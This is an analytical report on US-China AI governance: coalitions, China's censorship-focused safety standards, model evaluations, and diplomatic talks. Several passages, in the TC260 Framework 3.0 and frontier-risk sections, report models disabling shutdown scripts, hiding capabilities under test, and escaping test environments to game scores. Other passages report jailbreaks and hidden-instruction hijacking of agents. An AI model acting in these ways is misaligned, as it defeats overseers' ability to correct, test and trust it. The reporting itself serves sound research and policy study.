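In December 2025 Washington launched Pax Silica, a coalition to secure supplies of chips, AI models and critical minerals, with six allies and partners. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories, and the State Department had drafted a letter to 35 governments that had signed a separate American statement on AI. The draft, obtained by Reuters and reported in *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026), said that signing the Pax Silica declaration was incompatible with "membership in duplicative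 initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones.

The draft letter did not name WAICO, but a US official told Reuters that countries "can't have it both ways" and described an initiative China designed to advance "a competing vision for AI". Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both coalitions. As of mid-August the letter was undated and unsent, so it is evidence of what some officials wanted, not of settled policy.

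If Washington did send it, the United States would be doing much of what the 2023 initiative opposes, by forming an exclusive group to limit another country's access to resources for AI. Reuters described that as the purpose of making countries choose. China has not publicly asked WAICO's members to leave American groups, which makes its offer easier to accept. This restraint may reflect a weaker position, because countries such as Kazakhstan might choose Washington if forced to pick. Beijing has instead offered inducements, such as the help with technology exports it promised WAICO members in October.

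Chinese commentators overstate the contrast between the Chinese and American approaches. *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* presents two paths, an open and inclusive one led by China and an American one centred on export controls. But China now has its own draft controls on AI exports, and it has used its control of critical minerals, some of which chipmakers need, to retaliate in the tariff war that Trump began in 2025. Beijing can fairly say it was responding to American pressure, but its 2023 initiative opposes disrupting the AI supply chain and makes no exception for retaliation.

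### Evidence on China's motives

Training is the most concrete help China has offered. In September 2024 Wang Yi promised ten workshops on AI for developing countries by the end of 2025, and Xi's 5,000 training places are in addition to these. Spread over five years and divided equally among the 134 members of the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, the 5,000 places would give each country about seven a year. That would be useful to a small ministry but would not close the gap in AI between rich and poor countries. The 5,000 figure came from state media, and as of August nobody had independently confirmed it.

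A government that wanted only influence would also offer training, so China's motive can't be judged from the number of training places it provides, even if it delivers every one. The curriculum would be better evidence. Officials who learn how to test any model for dangerous abilities can use that skill on Chinese models as well as American ones, while those who learn only how to build services on Qwen will mostly become customers.

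Contested votes at the UN are better evidence of a country's position than the resolutions of 2024, which passed by consensus. In February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the 40 members of the new scientific panel on AI, the Associated Press reported. China voted in favour, while the United States and Paraguay voted against. China's vote is consistent with its support for a UN role, but it committed China to little, since the panel can only publish assessments. The American vote was consistent with what Kratsios had said five months earlier.

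China has been more cautious about rules for military AI, which would restrict it more. In November 2023 a General Assembly committee voted 164 to 5 to seek governments' views on autonomous weapons, with the United States in favour and China abstaining. In September 2024 about 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a blueprint for responsible military AI at a summit in Seoul, but China declined. At the next summit, in Spain in February 2026, neither country endorsed the final declaration. China's 2023 initiative had asked major countries to be prudent about military AI, yet China supported none of these texts, even though they were not binding. This suggests that the clause was not a high priority.

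None of China's proposals contains a rule on catastrophic risk that would clearly require a sacrifice from China. They do not require Chinese developers to publish test results, admit foreign inspectors or delay a release. By the standard of costly signals, the proposals are therefore weak evidence that China is sincere about safety. The lack of such rules is also weak evidence that it is insincere, because Washington has offered no binding international rule of its own, and few governments volunteer for inspections that others don't face. The texts neither confirm nor rule out Wong and Fedasiuk's suspicion that China's engagement may be more performative than substantive.

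WAICO's work could provide better evidence of whether it is an instrument of Chinese influence. Many of its members will rely on Chinese open-weight models, so they have good reason to ask how the developers tested them. If 26 members voted to require developers to publish such tests before release, and Chinese companies complied against their government's wishes, the Western charge would look much weaker. If Beijing kept the proposal off the agenda, that would support the charge more strongly than anything in the founding texts can.

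## China's domestic AI safety rules and the charge of censorship

Before releasing a chatbot to the public, a Chinese company must convince regulators that the chatbot will refuse to call for the overthrow of the socialist system. The rules do not require the company to test whether the chatbot would help someone make a pathogen. Critics who call China's AI safety system political control can therefore cite its binding rules. But since 2024, Chinese regulators have also warned about AI-assisted weapons and AI that escapes human control in non-binding guidance.

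### What companies must do before launch

The basic rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration and six other agencies issued in July 2023. They cover services that produce text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Providers must uphold "socialist core values" and must not generate content that incites subversion or harms the national image. They must also respect copyright and privacy and avoid discrimination. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm.

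The measures exempt research and development that a company does not offer to the public. A laboratory could therefore train a model that is very good at breaking into computers and use it internally without an assessment under these rules. The exemption makes sense if the danger lies in what a chatbot tells the public, but it leaves a large gap if the danger is a model that its own developer cannot control.

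TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, set out the details of the assessment in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003, 2024). In April 2025 the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued a national standard based on it, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect that November. DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft the standard.

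The "T" marks a recommended standard, so departing from it is not illegal in itself. But SAMR and SAC's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) is meant to support AI service filings, which gives companies a strong reason to comply. CSET, which translated the text, doubts that officials can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

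### Counting the political risks

The standard lists 31 risks in five categories and sets a minimum number of test questions for each:

| Category | Risks | Minimum test questions | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of socialist core values | 8 | 400 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography |
| Discrimination | 9 | 450 | Ethnicity, gender, age, health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | 100 | Copyright, trade secrets |
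| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | 140 | Privacy, defamation, harm to health |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | 40 | Inaccurate medical information |

Three of the 31 listed risks are plainly political: inciting subversion; endangering national security or harming the national image; and inciting separatism or undermining social stability. Another four can easily serve political ends: terrorism and extremism, ethnic hatred, "false and harmful information", and a catch-all for anything else the law prohibits. Authorities in Xinjiang, for example, have treated ordinary religious practice as extremism. So between 10% and 23% of the risks are political, depending on how many of those four are included.

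Most of the list would look familiar to a European regulator, but the standard gives political risks more weight than their number suggests. Companies must keep a library of banned keywords, with at least 200 for each risk in the first category and at least 100 for each kind of discrimination. The standard requires no keywords for privacy or copyright.

The list of 31 risks does not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control. An assessor might count instructions for making a pathogen as terrorism or harm to health, but the company does not have to include such a question. The 2024 document advised providers to watch for AI that could deceive people or copy itself, and for misuse in making malware and biological or chemical weapons. It included no test for these risks, and the 2025 standard omits the advice.

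*AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, has followed these rules closely. When the national standards came out, the newsletter concluded that they still addressed current harms and not the emerging risks of frontier models.

### How assessors test a question

The company writes a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks and updates it every month. Assessors draw at least 1,000 questions at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be free of every listed risk.

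A separate test covers refusals. The company writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. Assessors draw 300 or more from each set. The model has to refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second.

The first set contains requests the model should refuse, such as one for a leaflet calling for the overthrow of the socialist system. Out of 300 such questions, the model may answer at most 15. The second set contains questions it should answer, such as how China's legislature works. This set must cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse everything that touches on politics.

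A question about how many people died in the famine of 1959–61 is harder to classify. The company may have to let the model answer because the question concerns history, but in the content test an assessor could mark an accurate answer as harming the national image. The safest answer for the company repeats the official account or says very little, and a chatbot trained to answer this way will mislead people more often than it refuses to answer.

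The refusal test does more than the content test to enforce political control. For the content test, a company must write at least 50 questions on each of the three plainly political risks. If it writes only that minimum, 150 of its 2,000 questions will cover these risks, and a draw of 1,000 will include about 75 of them. A model that failed all 75 and nothing else would score 92.5% and pass. For the refusal test, the minimum is 20 questions per risk, or 60 out of 500, and a draw of 300 would include about 36 of them. A model that answered all 36 would fail, because it may answer no more than 15 of the 300.

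The standard also bars companies from training on a source if more than 5% of a sample from it is illegal or "unhealthy" content, which includes the political risks. Filtering out detailed papers on pathogens in the same way could make a model less useful to terrorists, but the standard does not require this.

### Loss of control in the safety frameworks

TC260 has treated catastrophic risk at much greater length in its AI Safety Governance Framework, which it has updated every September since 2024. It warned in version 1.0 that AI could greatly reduce the skill people need to make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and that AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself and try to seize control from humans. AI Safety in China called this a substantial treatment of frontier risks. The same committee had issued TC260-003 a little over six months before version 1.0.

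TC260's Version 2.0 added a principle on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, called this a "major leap" on the Cyberspace Administration's website, according to China Daily (2025). Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and a fuller treatment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They also found that the Party's focus on "information content risks" was as strong as ever.

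TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published on 14 September 2026, gives more concrete warnings. It cites reports of models that disabled the scripts meant to shut them down, and of others that noticed they were being tested and hid what they could do. It also mentions models that broke out of a test environment and attacked real systems to improve their scores, which closely resembles the accident that had alarmed Amodei. The preface says that AI has begun to improve itself and that people may lose the ability to predict or control its development. These passages are evidence against the view that Chinese officials mean only censorship when they talk about AI safety.

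The same chapter lists export controls as a safety risk. TC260 writes that "individual countries" use them to create barriers to development and maliciously cut off the global supply of AI chips, software and services. Listing export controls this way makes sense in Chinese because *anquan* covers security of supply as well as safety from accidents. But it puts Beijing's trade dispute with Washington into a technical document about dangerous models, and an American official could quote the passage as proof that Chinese safety language has a strategic aim.

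Biological misuse has had less consistent attention. AI Safety in China noted that China's arms control white paper of late 2025 discussed AI in connection with dual-use chemicals but no other way AI might help with weapons of mass destruction. Concordia AI reported that by September 2026 the country's AI regulator had raised biological risks together with loss of control.

China's senior leaders have also addressed AI safety. A speaker interviewed by China Media Project pointed out that a major Party decision of 2024 called for an AI safety supervision system in a passage on public safety, not on controlling content. In July 2026 Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes this line as a sign that Beijing is willing to cooperate. MIRI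 is an American institute that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction.

DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* is more cautious. It identifies the speech as Xi's first known reference to losing control of AI in particular, but doubts that he meant an AI pursuing its own aims. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* thinks that the issue has risen much higher on the government's agenda, but that the leadership has not made up its mind. That fits the texts, in which the warnings grow stronger every year while the obligations hardly change.

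The legal scholar Wen Yuheng told state television that the framework is not binding law but that regulators can use it as a yardstick for companies, according to 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) (roughly, "AI safety governance, upgraded again!"). In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) (roughly, "What Framework 3.0 focuses on"), Wang Zhiwei, an official at a technical centre of the Cyberspace Administration, says that China still urgently needs regular professional testing of models' safety guardrails.

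### Chen Yixin on control and speed

Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, gave a more political account of the dangers on 13 September 2026, the day before TC260 published version 3.0. His ministry handles intelligence and counter-intelligence. Writing in *China Cyberspace*, a magazine run by the Cyberspace Administration, he listed six principal risks, including one to the security of the political regime, according to *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026).

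Chen's greatest worry was that "hostile forces" would use AI for "cognitive war". According to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, his examples were fake videos, generated text and automated social media accounts that spread political rumours and stir up social divisions. He also warned that AI was getting better at finding flaws in computer systems and writing malware to exploit them. That is a catastrophic risk if the systems run a power grid. Chen raised it in the same essay as political rumours, where he also complained that countries ahead in AI might use national security as a reason to restrict technology.

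Yet Chen did not want China to slow its AI development. In Cowhig's translation, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026), he calls innovation the primary driving force and security the "baseline requirement", and says China should treat AI as a strategic industry. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that he wanted the country to build a comprehensive system for controlling the risks swiftly, so that AI could develop in a healthy and orderly way.

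Chen's position is consistent if the main danger comes from enemies who use AI against the Party. Slower development would then weaken China against them, while tighter control of users and content would help. His position is less convincing if the danger comes from the AI itself, because policing users better does not give researchers the extra time Amodei wanted for learning to control the models.

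Chen's essay is good evidence of how China's security services see AI, but those services do not write the AI rules, and an intelligence chief in any country would emphasise foreign threats. But the Cyberspace Administration printed the essay in its own magazine and also guided the drafting of version 3.0, so it evidently sees no conflict between Chen's fear of rumours and the committee's fear of models that resist shutdown.

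### What tests of Chinese models measure

*Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models*, published in September 2025, was the first large comparison of Chinese and American models by CAISI, the US government's testing centre. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. In the jailbreak test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of malicious requests. CAISI also tested how easily an attacker could hijack an agent by hiding malicious instructions in material the agent had to read during a task. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as the American ones to obey the hidden instructions, and some sent phishing emails or ran malware in the simulation.

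These tests measure how easily someone can get round a model's safeguards, but not how much damage the model could then do. A weak model that agrees to design a weapon is less dangerous than a strong one that agrees only one time in twelve.

CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. Its later evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking found that the model was heavily censored in Chinese but much less so in English. This suggests that Moonshot was mainly trying to satisfy regulators at home, since a company trying to spread propaganda abroad would have concentrated on English.

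CAISI's mandate clearly influenced the choice of tests. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the Commerce Department to evaluate Chinese models, through CAISI, for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship". It did not order a matching test of whether American models repeat Washington's talking points. When the DeepSeek results appeared, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented them as proof that relying on foreign AI is dangerous, which is also an argument for buying American AI.

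The mandate is a weaker reason to doubt the security results, because other testers have found similar flaws. Britain's AI Security Institute found that users could get past DeepSeek's cybersecurity guardrails by asking again, according to AI Under Heaven, a newsletter on Chinese AI. A major Chinese think tank with state ties, which had no reason to help Lutnick sell American software, also tested coding models. It found that most lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks, AI Safety in China reported.

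The academic study *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu, 2026) measured censorship with a more transparent design. It repeatedly put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models. DeepSeek refused 36% and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while the GPT and Llama models refused less than 3%. The Chinese models also gave shorter and less accurate answers. One described Liu Xiaobo, the dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

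Some of this could come from training on already censored text from the Chinese internet. Pan and Xu tested this by asking the models questions in both Chinese and English. The gap between Chinese and American models was larger than that between the two languages, which suggests that deliberate choices by the developers played a part as well as the data.

CAISI's 94% comes from a jailbreak, whereas Pan and Xu asked their questions directly, so the two sets of results don't show that DeepSeek trains its models to refuse dissidents but not criminals. In January 2025 Promptfoo, an American company that tests AI systems, put 1,360 politically sensitive prompts to DeepSeek's R1. The model refused about 85% of them, but simple changes of wording got past the refusals. DeepSeek's early safeguards were therefore weak against anyone determined to get round them, on politics as well as crime.

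Political training can also make a model less safe in the ordinary sense. The American security company CrowdStrike asked R1 to write software and found serious flaws in 19% of its programs. When CrowdStrike added that the customer was in Tibet, the share rose to 27%. The company thought this was probably an accident of training, in which the model had learned to associate certain words with bad behaviour. If so, the censorship harmed users who had asked nothing political.

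### Frontier-risk work in Chinese laboratories

The best evidence against the charge of censorship is Chinese safety research unrelated to political content. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing the risks of frontier models. It sets "red lines" that no model should cross and "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings. The laboratory then tested leading Chinese and foreign models for seven dangers, including help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, self-replication and strategic deception, but not for subversion or harm to the national image.

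No model crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation, and some reasoning models crossed it for self-replication or deception. The laboratory could not rule out that most models had reached the yellow line for biological and chemical weapons. The weapons result covers Chinese models and reflects poorly on their makers, so a state-backed body that used safety only as a cover for censorship would have had little reason to publish it.

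Concordia AI has run its own monitoring since then. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August its risk indices had risen severalfold, and several models had crossed a key threshold. It also reported that ByteDance had set up a new safety department, that Moonshot had moved to curb the use of Kimi for cyberattacks, and that Z.AI had released its GLM-5.3 model in stages. A staged release is modest evidence that a company takes safety seriously, since users who have to wait may go to a competitor.

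These steps are more informative than the Chinese companies' safety pledge of December 2024, which required little sacrifice. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, reports that Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, and Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.AI, have also begun to speak publicly about artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) and the need for safety evaluation. Like the pledge, these statements require little sacrifice.

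Outsiders can see only part of the safety work that Chinese AI companies do. In September 2025 the South China Morning Post, citing an unnamed source, reported that DeepSeek had tested its models internally for self-replication and for use in cyberattacks but had not published the results. That may help explain why Anthropic found so few published safety tests from Chinese laboratories. An unpublished test can still make a model safer, but it gives foreign governments no reason for confidence. Chinese companies that want foreign trust could easily publish more of their results.

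China's official AI safety work is limited. Leading Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China #19*, 2025). In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) call the launch a pivotal moment for China's governance of frontier AI but see substantial obstacles at home. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, the association has limited resources and is a coalition of existing bodies because the government did not want to choose among rival institutions.

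Some Chinese experts also think that loss of control deserves less attention than other problems. The think tank that tested the coding models ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon. That judgment was defensible in late 2025, when the think tank made it, and many American officials would have agreed, but the incidents that TC260 described in version 3.0 make it harder to defend.

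### Compulsory censorship and voluntary safety

Censorship and work on catastrophic risk exist side by side in China, often in the same institutions, but the government enforces them very differently. A company that neglects political content may be unable to launch its chatbot, whereas guarding against biological misuse is only a standards committee's recommendation.

This inequality supports a narrower charge than the one Western critics usually make. Wong and Fedasiuk remark that Chinese rules treat model safety mainly as regime security, which is accurate for the 2023 measures and the two standards but not for the frameworks or the laboratories. It would be wrong to infer from the rules that Chinese scientists or regulators don't believe in the other dangers.

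Washington does no better on compulsory testing. No federal law requires an American company to test a frontier model before release, and testing by CAISI is voluntary. Since January 2026 California has required large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents. That is more than Beijing requires, but most of the Trump administration officials who criticise China's rules would not want to cite California's in America's favour. An executive order of July 2025 also sets a political standard by requiring the AI that federal agencies buy to be ideologically neutral, though companies remain free to sell other models to the public.

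Compulsory work on content may still crowd out voluntary work on catastrophic risk. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that Chinese experts and people in the industry concentrate on practical matters such as chip restrictions, model filing and content compliance. A safety team that has to update its keywords every week and its questions every month has less time to study deception. Nobody has measured the size of this effect.

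The same requirements have also given China a routine that the United States lacks, in which companies test a model before launch and officials can hold it back. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that TC260 now has a working group on AI safety. TC260 could extend the routine to other dangers. Adding help with biological weapons to the list as the 32nd risk would take a few lines of text, and each company would have to write at most 50 more questions, the highest number the standard requires for any one risk.

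## The Geneva talks and the nuclear statement of 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and agreed on almost nothing. Six months later, their presidents agreed in Lima that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. China complained about chip controls both times, so that complaint alone cannot explain why the first meeting stalled.

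### Seven hours in Geneva

When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside, California, in November 2023, they agreed that government experts should discuss the risks of advanced AI. Officials from the two countries met for seven hours in a Geneva hotel on 14 May 2024, with about nine people on each side, as The Japan Times (2024) reported.

Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council (the president's foreign policy staff) and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. Chhabra later joined Anthropic and argued its case for chip controls in the Senate. The Commerce Department, which administers those controls, also sent officials. Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) lists the other bodies represented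 in his delegation as the science ministry, the industry ministry, the state planning commission, the Cyberspace Administration and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

In Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the two sides would discuss AI's technological risks, global governance and "other issues of respective concern". The last item left room for disagreement, since chips were plainly one of China's concerns. According to TechCentral, an American official had told reporters that "our technology protection policies are not up for negotiation" and had ruled out any cooperation on frontier research.

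After the talks, each government published a summary calling them constructive. The White House wrote that the Americans had raised "the misuse of AI, including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China), and did not mention chips. The Chinese foreign ministry wrote, in Geopolitechs' translation, that China had taken a "stern stance" on American restrictions and pressure, and did not mention the charge of misuse. The ministry also wanted the United Nations to lead on AI governance. The White House wrote of building a global consensus on safe AI but did not mention the UN. Neither government announced a specific danger that they would work on together.

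### Experts, diplomats and chips

In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, Chris McGuire blames the Chinese delegation, writing that Washington sent "leading technical experts" who outlined the greatest shared risks, while Beijing sent "diplomats who complained about U.S. export controls on AI chips". He concludes that China treats safety talks as a way to get the technology it needs to catch up. McGuire led policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council, so he was well placed to know, but he was also judging his own side's work. His account also supports his case for "maximum pressure" on China through tighter controls.

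Four people who attended the talks gave a similar account in the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). They said the Chinese officials dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls, so McGuire is probably right about the complaint.

McGuire's contrast between experts and diplomats is less convincing. Four of the six Chinese bodies at the talks deal with technology or economic planning, and one of them is the regulator that approves chatbots. Asia Society thinks both governments relied on generalists and neither brought enough technical skill. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, agree with McGuire that the delegations were mismatched. The lists of ministries don't show how much expertise each delegation had, because a science ministry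 may send an administrator and a foreign ministry may send someone who understands AI well.

Chinese scholars defended their officials for complaining. In Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024), Li Haidong of China Foreign Affairs University said the delegation had pointed out "inappropriate actions" by the United States because China wants AI to benefit everyone. Lü Xiang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences thought American hardliners would not change. Neither scholar took part in the talks. They agree with McGuire about what the Chinese officials did, but not about whether chips were a fair subject for a meeting on the dangers of AI.

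McGuire also leaves out the more positive parts of the talks. The Japan Times reported that officials on both sides stressed that they wanted to prevent disasters such as a computer-triggered nuclear war. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) concedes that the meeting had no significant results but says the two sides identified critical risks that needed more work. Sullivan was Biden's national security adviser and has reason to defend the talks, but his account suggests that the Chinese officials did more than complain.

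Chinese officials may also have been sincere in calling runaway AI an academic concern. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that they found loss of control "a bit abstract" because Chinese companies were focused on using AI throughout the economy. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubts that China is that uninterested in the most powerful AI or that unaware of its risks. Four months after Geneva, the Chinese standards committee TC260 warned that AI might one day try to seize control from humans. "One day" fits the view that the danger was still theoretical, but the warning shows that some Chinese officials already thought the danger belonged in government guidance.

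### The missing second round

In late August 2024 Sullivan met Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, near Beijing. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported in *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024) that they had agreed to hold a second round of AI talks "at an appropriate time". The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting* (2024) mentions only "next steps" on AI safety and risk. A month later the Chinese scholar Peng (2024) still described the second round as an agreed plan in *China, U.S. Should Get Together on AI*.

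The two governments agreed to meet again despite their dispute over chips. In the same conversation, Wang urged Washington to end its "suppression" of Chinese technology, and Sullivan replied that the United States would keep protecting advanced technology that could undermine its security. Neither government gave a date for the AI talks or a reason for waiting. Beijing may have been in no hurry, since Sullivan thought it saw AI diplomacy as a long-term process.

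The American election then ended the effort. Sullivan said he urged Donald Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue. He said they took a "far more laissez-faire" view of AI and did not seem particularly interested. Asia Society notes that neither the Geneva channel nor Center's post at the State Department survived the change of government. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* describes a two-year freeze in direct government contact on AI safety.

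Either government could have been responsible for the delay before November 2024. After January 2025, the delay continued mainly because the new US administration did not want the talks. The record does not support the idea that China walked out of the talks over chips.

### One sentence in Lima

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, during a summit of Pacific economies. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". *Xi meets Biden in Lima* (2024), the English account from China's Ministry of Commerce, uses the same phrase.

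The original Chinese, in a report by the Xinhua journalists Han and Yang, can also mean that the two countries should uphold an existing decision that humans control the use of nuclear weapons. Humans stay in control on either reading, so this ambiguity matters much less than the two meanings of *anquan*.

On other subjects the two governments published different accounts:

| Subject | American readout | Chinese readout |
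|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Human control over the decision to use them | The same |
| Risks of AI | Need to address them and improve AI safety | Not mentioned |
| Military AI | Develop it in a "prudent and responsible manner" | Not mentioned |
| Cooperation on AI | Improve it and promote AI for good | Enhance it and promote AI for good |
| Technology controls | Necessary to protect American security | National security should not be a pretext for containing others |

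The words "prudent and responsible" closely match those in China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, so their absence from the Chinese readout is odd. Chinese officials may not have wanted to publicise a general promise about military AI so soon after declining to endorse the Seoul blueprint on the subject.

The 2024 nuclear statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the information behind that decision. If an AI warning system mistook a satellite launch for a missile attack, and a president who trusted it ordered a nuclear strike, the order would not break the promise, because a human made the decision. The Los Angeles Times therefore overstates the agreement when it describes it as one to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. The United States had promised more in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which kept a human involved in all actions critical to "informing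 and executing" a president's decision.

### Why the presidents could agree

Sullivan writes that the joint statement took more than a year to negotiate. Officials must therefore have started months before the Geneva meeting, though they may have used it to make progress. In Lima, Sullivan told reporters that there had been no such agreement at Woodside (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

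He gives two reasons for the delay. Chinese officials distrust American proposals for reducing risk, and Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies, so agreeing with Washington would put China visibly at odds with Moscow. China was slow on nuclear matters generally. *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals* (Liang and Kuramitsu, 2024) reports that it had not given a substantive answer to three American proposals for reducing strategic risks and had declined to schedule another meeting on arms control.

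The promise was easy to accept in one respect, because neither country had to give up a weapon it wanted. In *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva* (Keaten, 2024), Paul Scharre, an American expert on military AI, called human control of nuclear weapons "a low bar" and pointed out that China's military had not made the promise that the United States made in 2022. Still, the Communist Party insists on commanding the armed forces and is unlikely to want software to start a nuclear war. MacCarthy and Schonander think that both governments already held the policy and negotiated only when and where to announce it. McGuire says nuclear weapons are probably "a class of one", because he sees no other military use of AI that both countries would willingly give up.

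The statement had few military drawbacks, which explains why the two countries could agree, but not why they took so long. If Sullivan is right about Russia, the drawback for China was diplomatic.

Keeping the promise also didn't require China to have American chips, or either government to show the other a model or let in an inspector. The presidents could therefore keep arguing about export controls without endangering it. Talking about AI risks in Geneva required no chips either, but the officials in Lima had the advantage of a single sentence that each government could accept or refuse.

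In both countries the top leadership makes the final decision to use nuclear weapons, so Biden and Xi were largely making a promise about their own conduct. They did not need a ministry to write rules or a company to change its products. A promise to test whether frontier models can help with biological weapons would require both, and in 2024 neither government had a single agency that could evaluate such models and stop their release.

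Unofficial talks between experts may have helped the two governments prepare. Brookings' *From Geneva AI security and US-China dialogue* describes the think tank's long-running dialogue with Tsinghua University as a place to explore issues before governments had fully developed their positions. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) reports that other American and Chinese experts with close government ties met in Thailand during the week of the Geneva talks. A third group, which included a former Chinese ambassador to Washington and former US treasury secretary Larry Summers, met by video in August, according to CPIFA's *The Second Meeting of the China-U.S. AI Track Two Dialogue Held Successfully* (2024).

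There is no direct evidence that any of these groups supplied the sentence or persuaded Xi to accept it. They may have helped, since the dates are consistent with their influence and people who know each other's arguments can negotiate more easily. But experts also discussed many other dangers of AI that their governments did not later address, so their preparation cannot have been enough by itself to produce an agreement.

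### What an unverified promise is worth

One objection is that anyone can make such a promise. The presidents did not sign a treaty or agree on inspections. Sullivan himself warns that inspectors can count missiles much more easily than algorithms, and McGuire thinks China would be unlikely to keep an AI agreement that constrained it. By the standard of costly signals, a government's promise to do what it already intended is weak evidence that it cares about AI safety.

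The evidence is a little stronger if China annoyed Russia by agreeing, because it must then have wanted something from the agreement. That could have been a smoother relationship with Washington as easily as safer nuclear weapons. Sullivan, who helped secure the agreement, is also the main source for the claim that it was hard to get.

The lack of verification matters less here than in most agreements because neither country would gain much by cheating. Inspectors are most needed when a government could benefit from secretly breaking an agreement, such as by training a powerful model during an agreed pause. But because neither country wants to break this promise, it also changes little. In Lima, Sullivan said he saw no imminent risk of anyone giving AI control of nuclear weapons. He was worried about two nuclear powers being unable to agree on anything about AI, and valued the statement as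 a first step. In 2026, Asia Society still considered it the two countries' only concrete understanding on AI.

### Complaint, condition or bargaining position

China did not require Washington to ease the chip controls before it would discuss AI safety. It came to Geneva after an American official had ruled out negotiating over technology protection, agreed in August to meet again, and accepted the nuclear statement in November. Beijing did impose conditions on arms control talks with Washington, which its foreign ministry put on hold in July 2024 because of American weapons sales to Taiwan.

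There is little evidence of a bargain either. A bargaining position needs an offer, such as publishing safety tests in return for chip licences. McGuire's view that Beijing saw the dialogue as a route to technology would fit such an offer, but he does not describe one. After Geneva, Geopolitechs wrote only that China "might be linking" AI governance to American pressure on its industry. If Beijing had been saving concessions to trade for chips, the nuclear statement would have been an obvious one to hold back, because Biden was about to leave office and wanted a result. Xi agreed to it without getting looser chip controls in return, and less than two months later Washington issued the AI Diffusion Rule.

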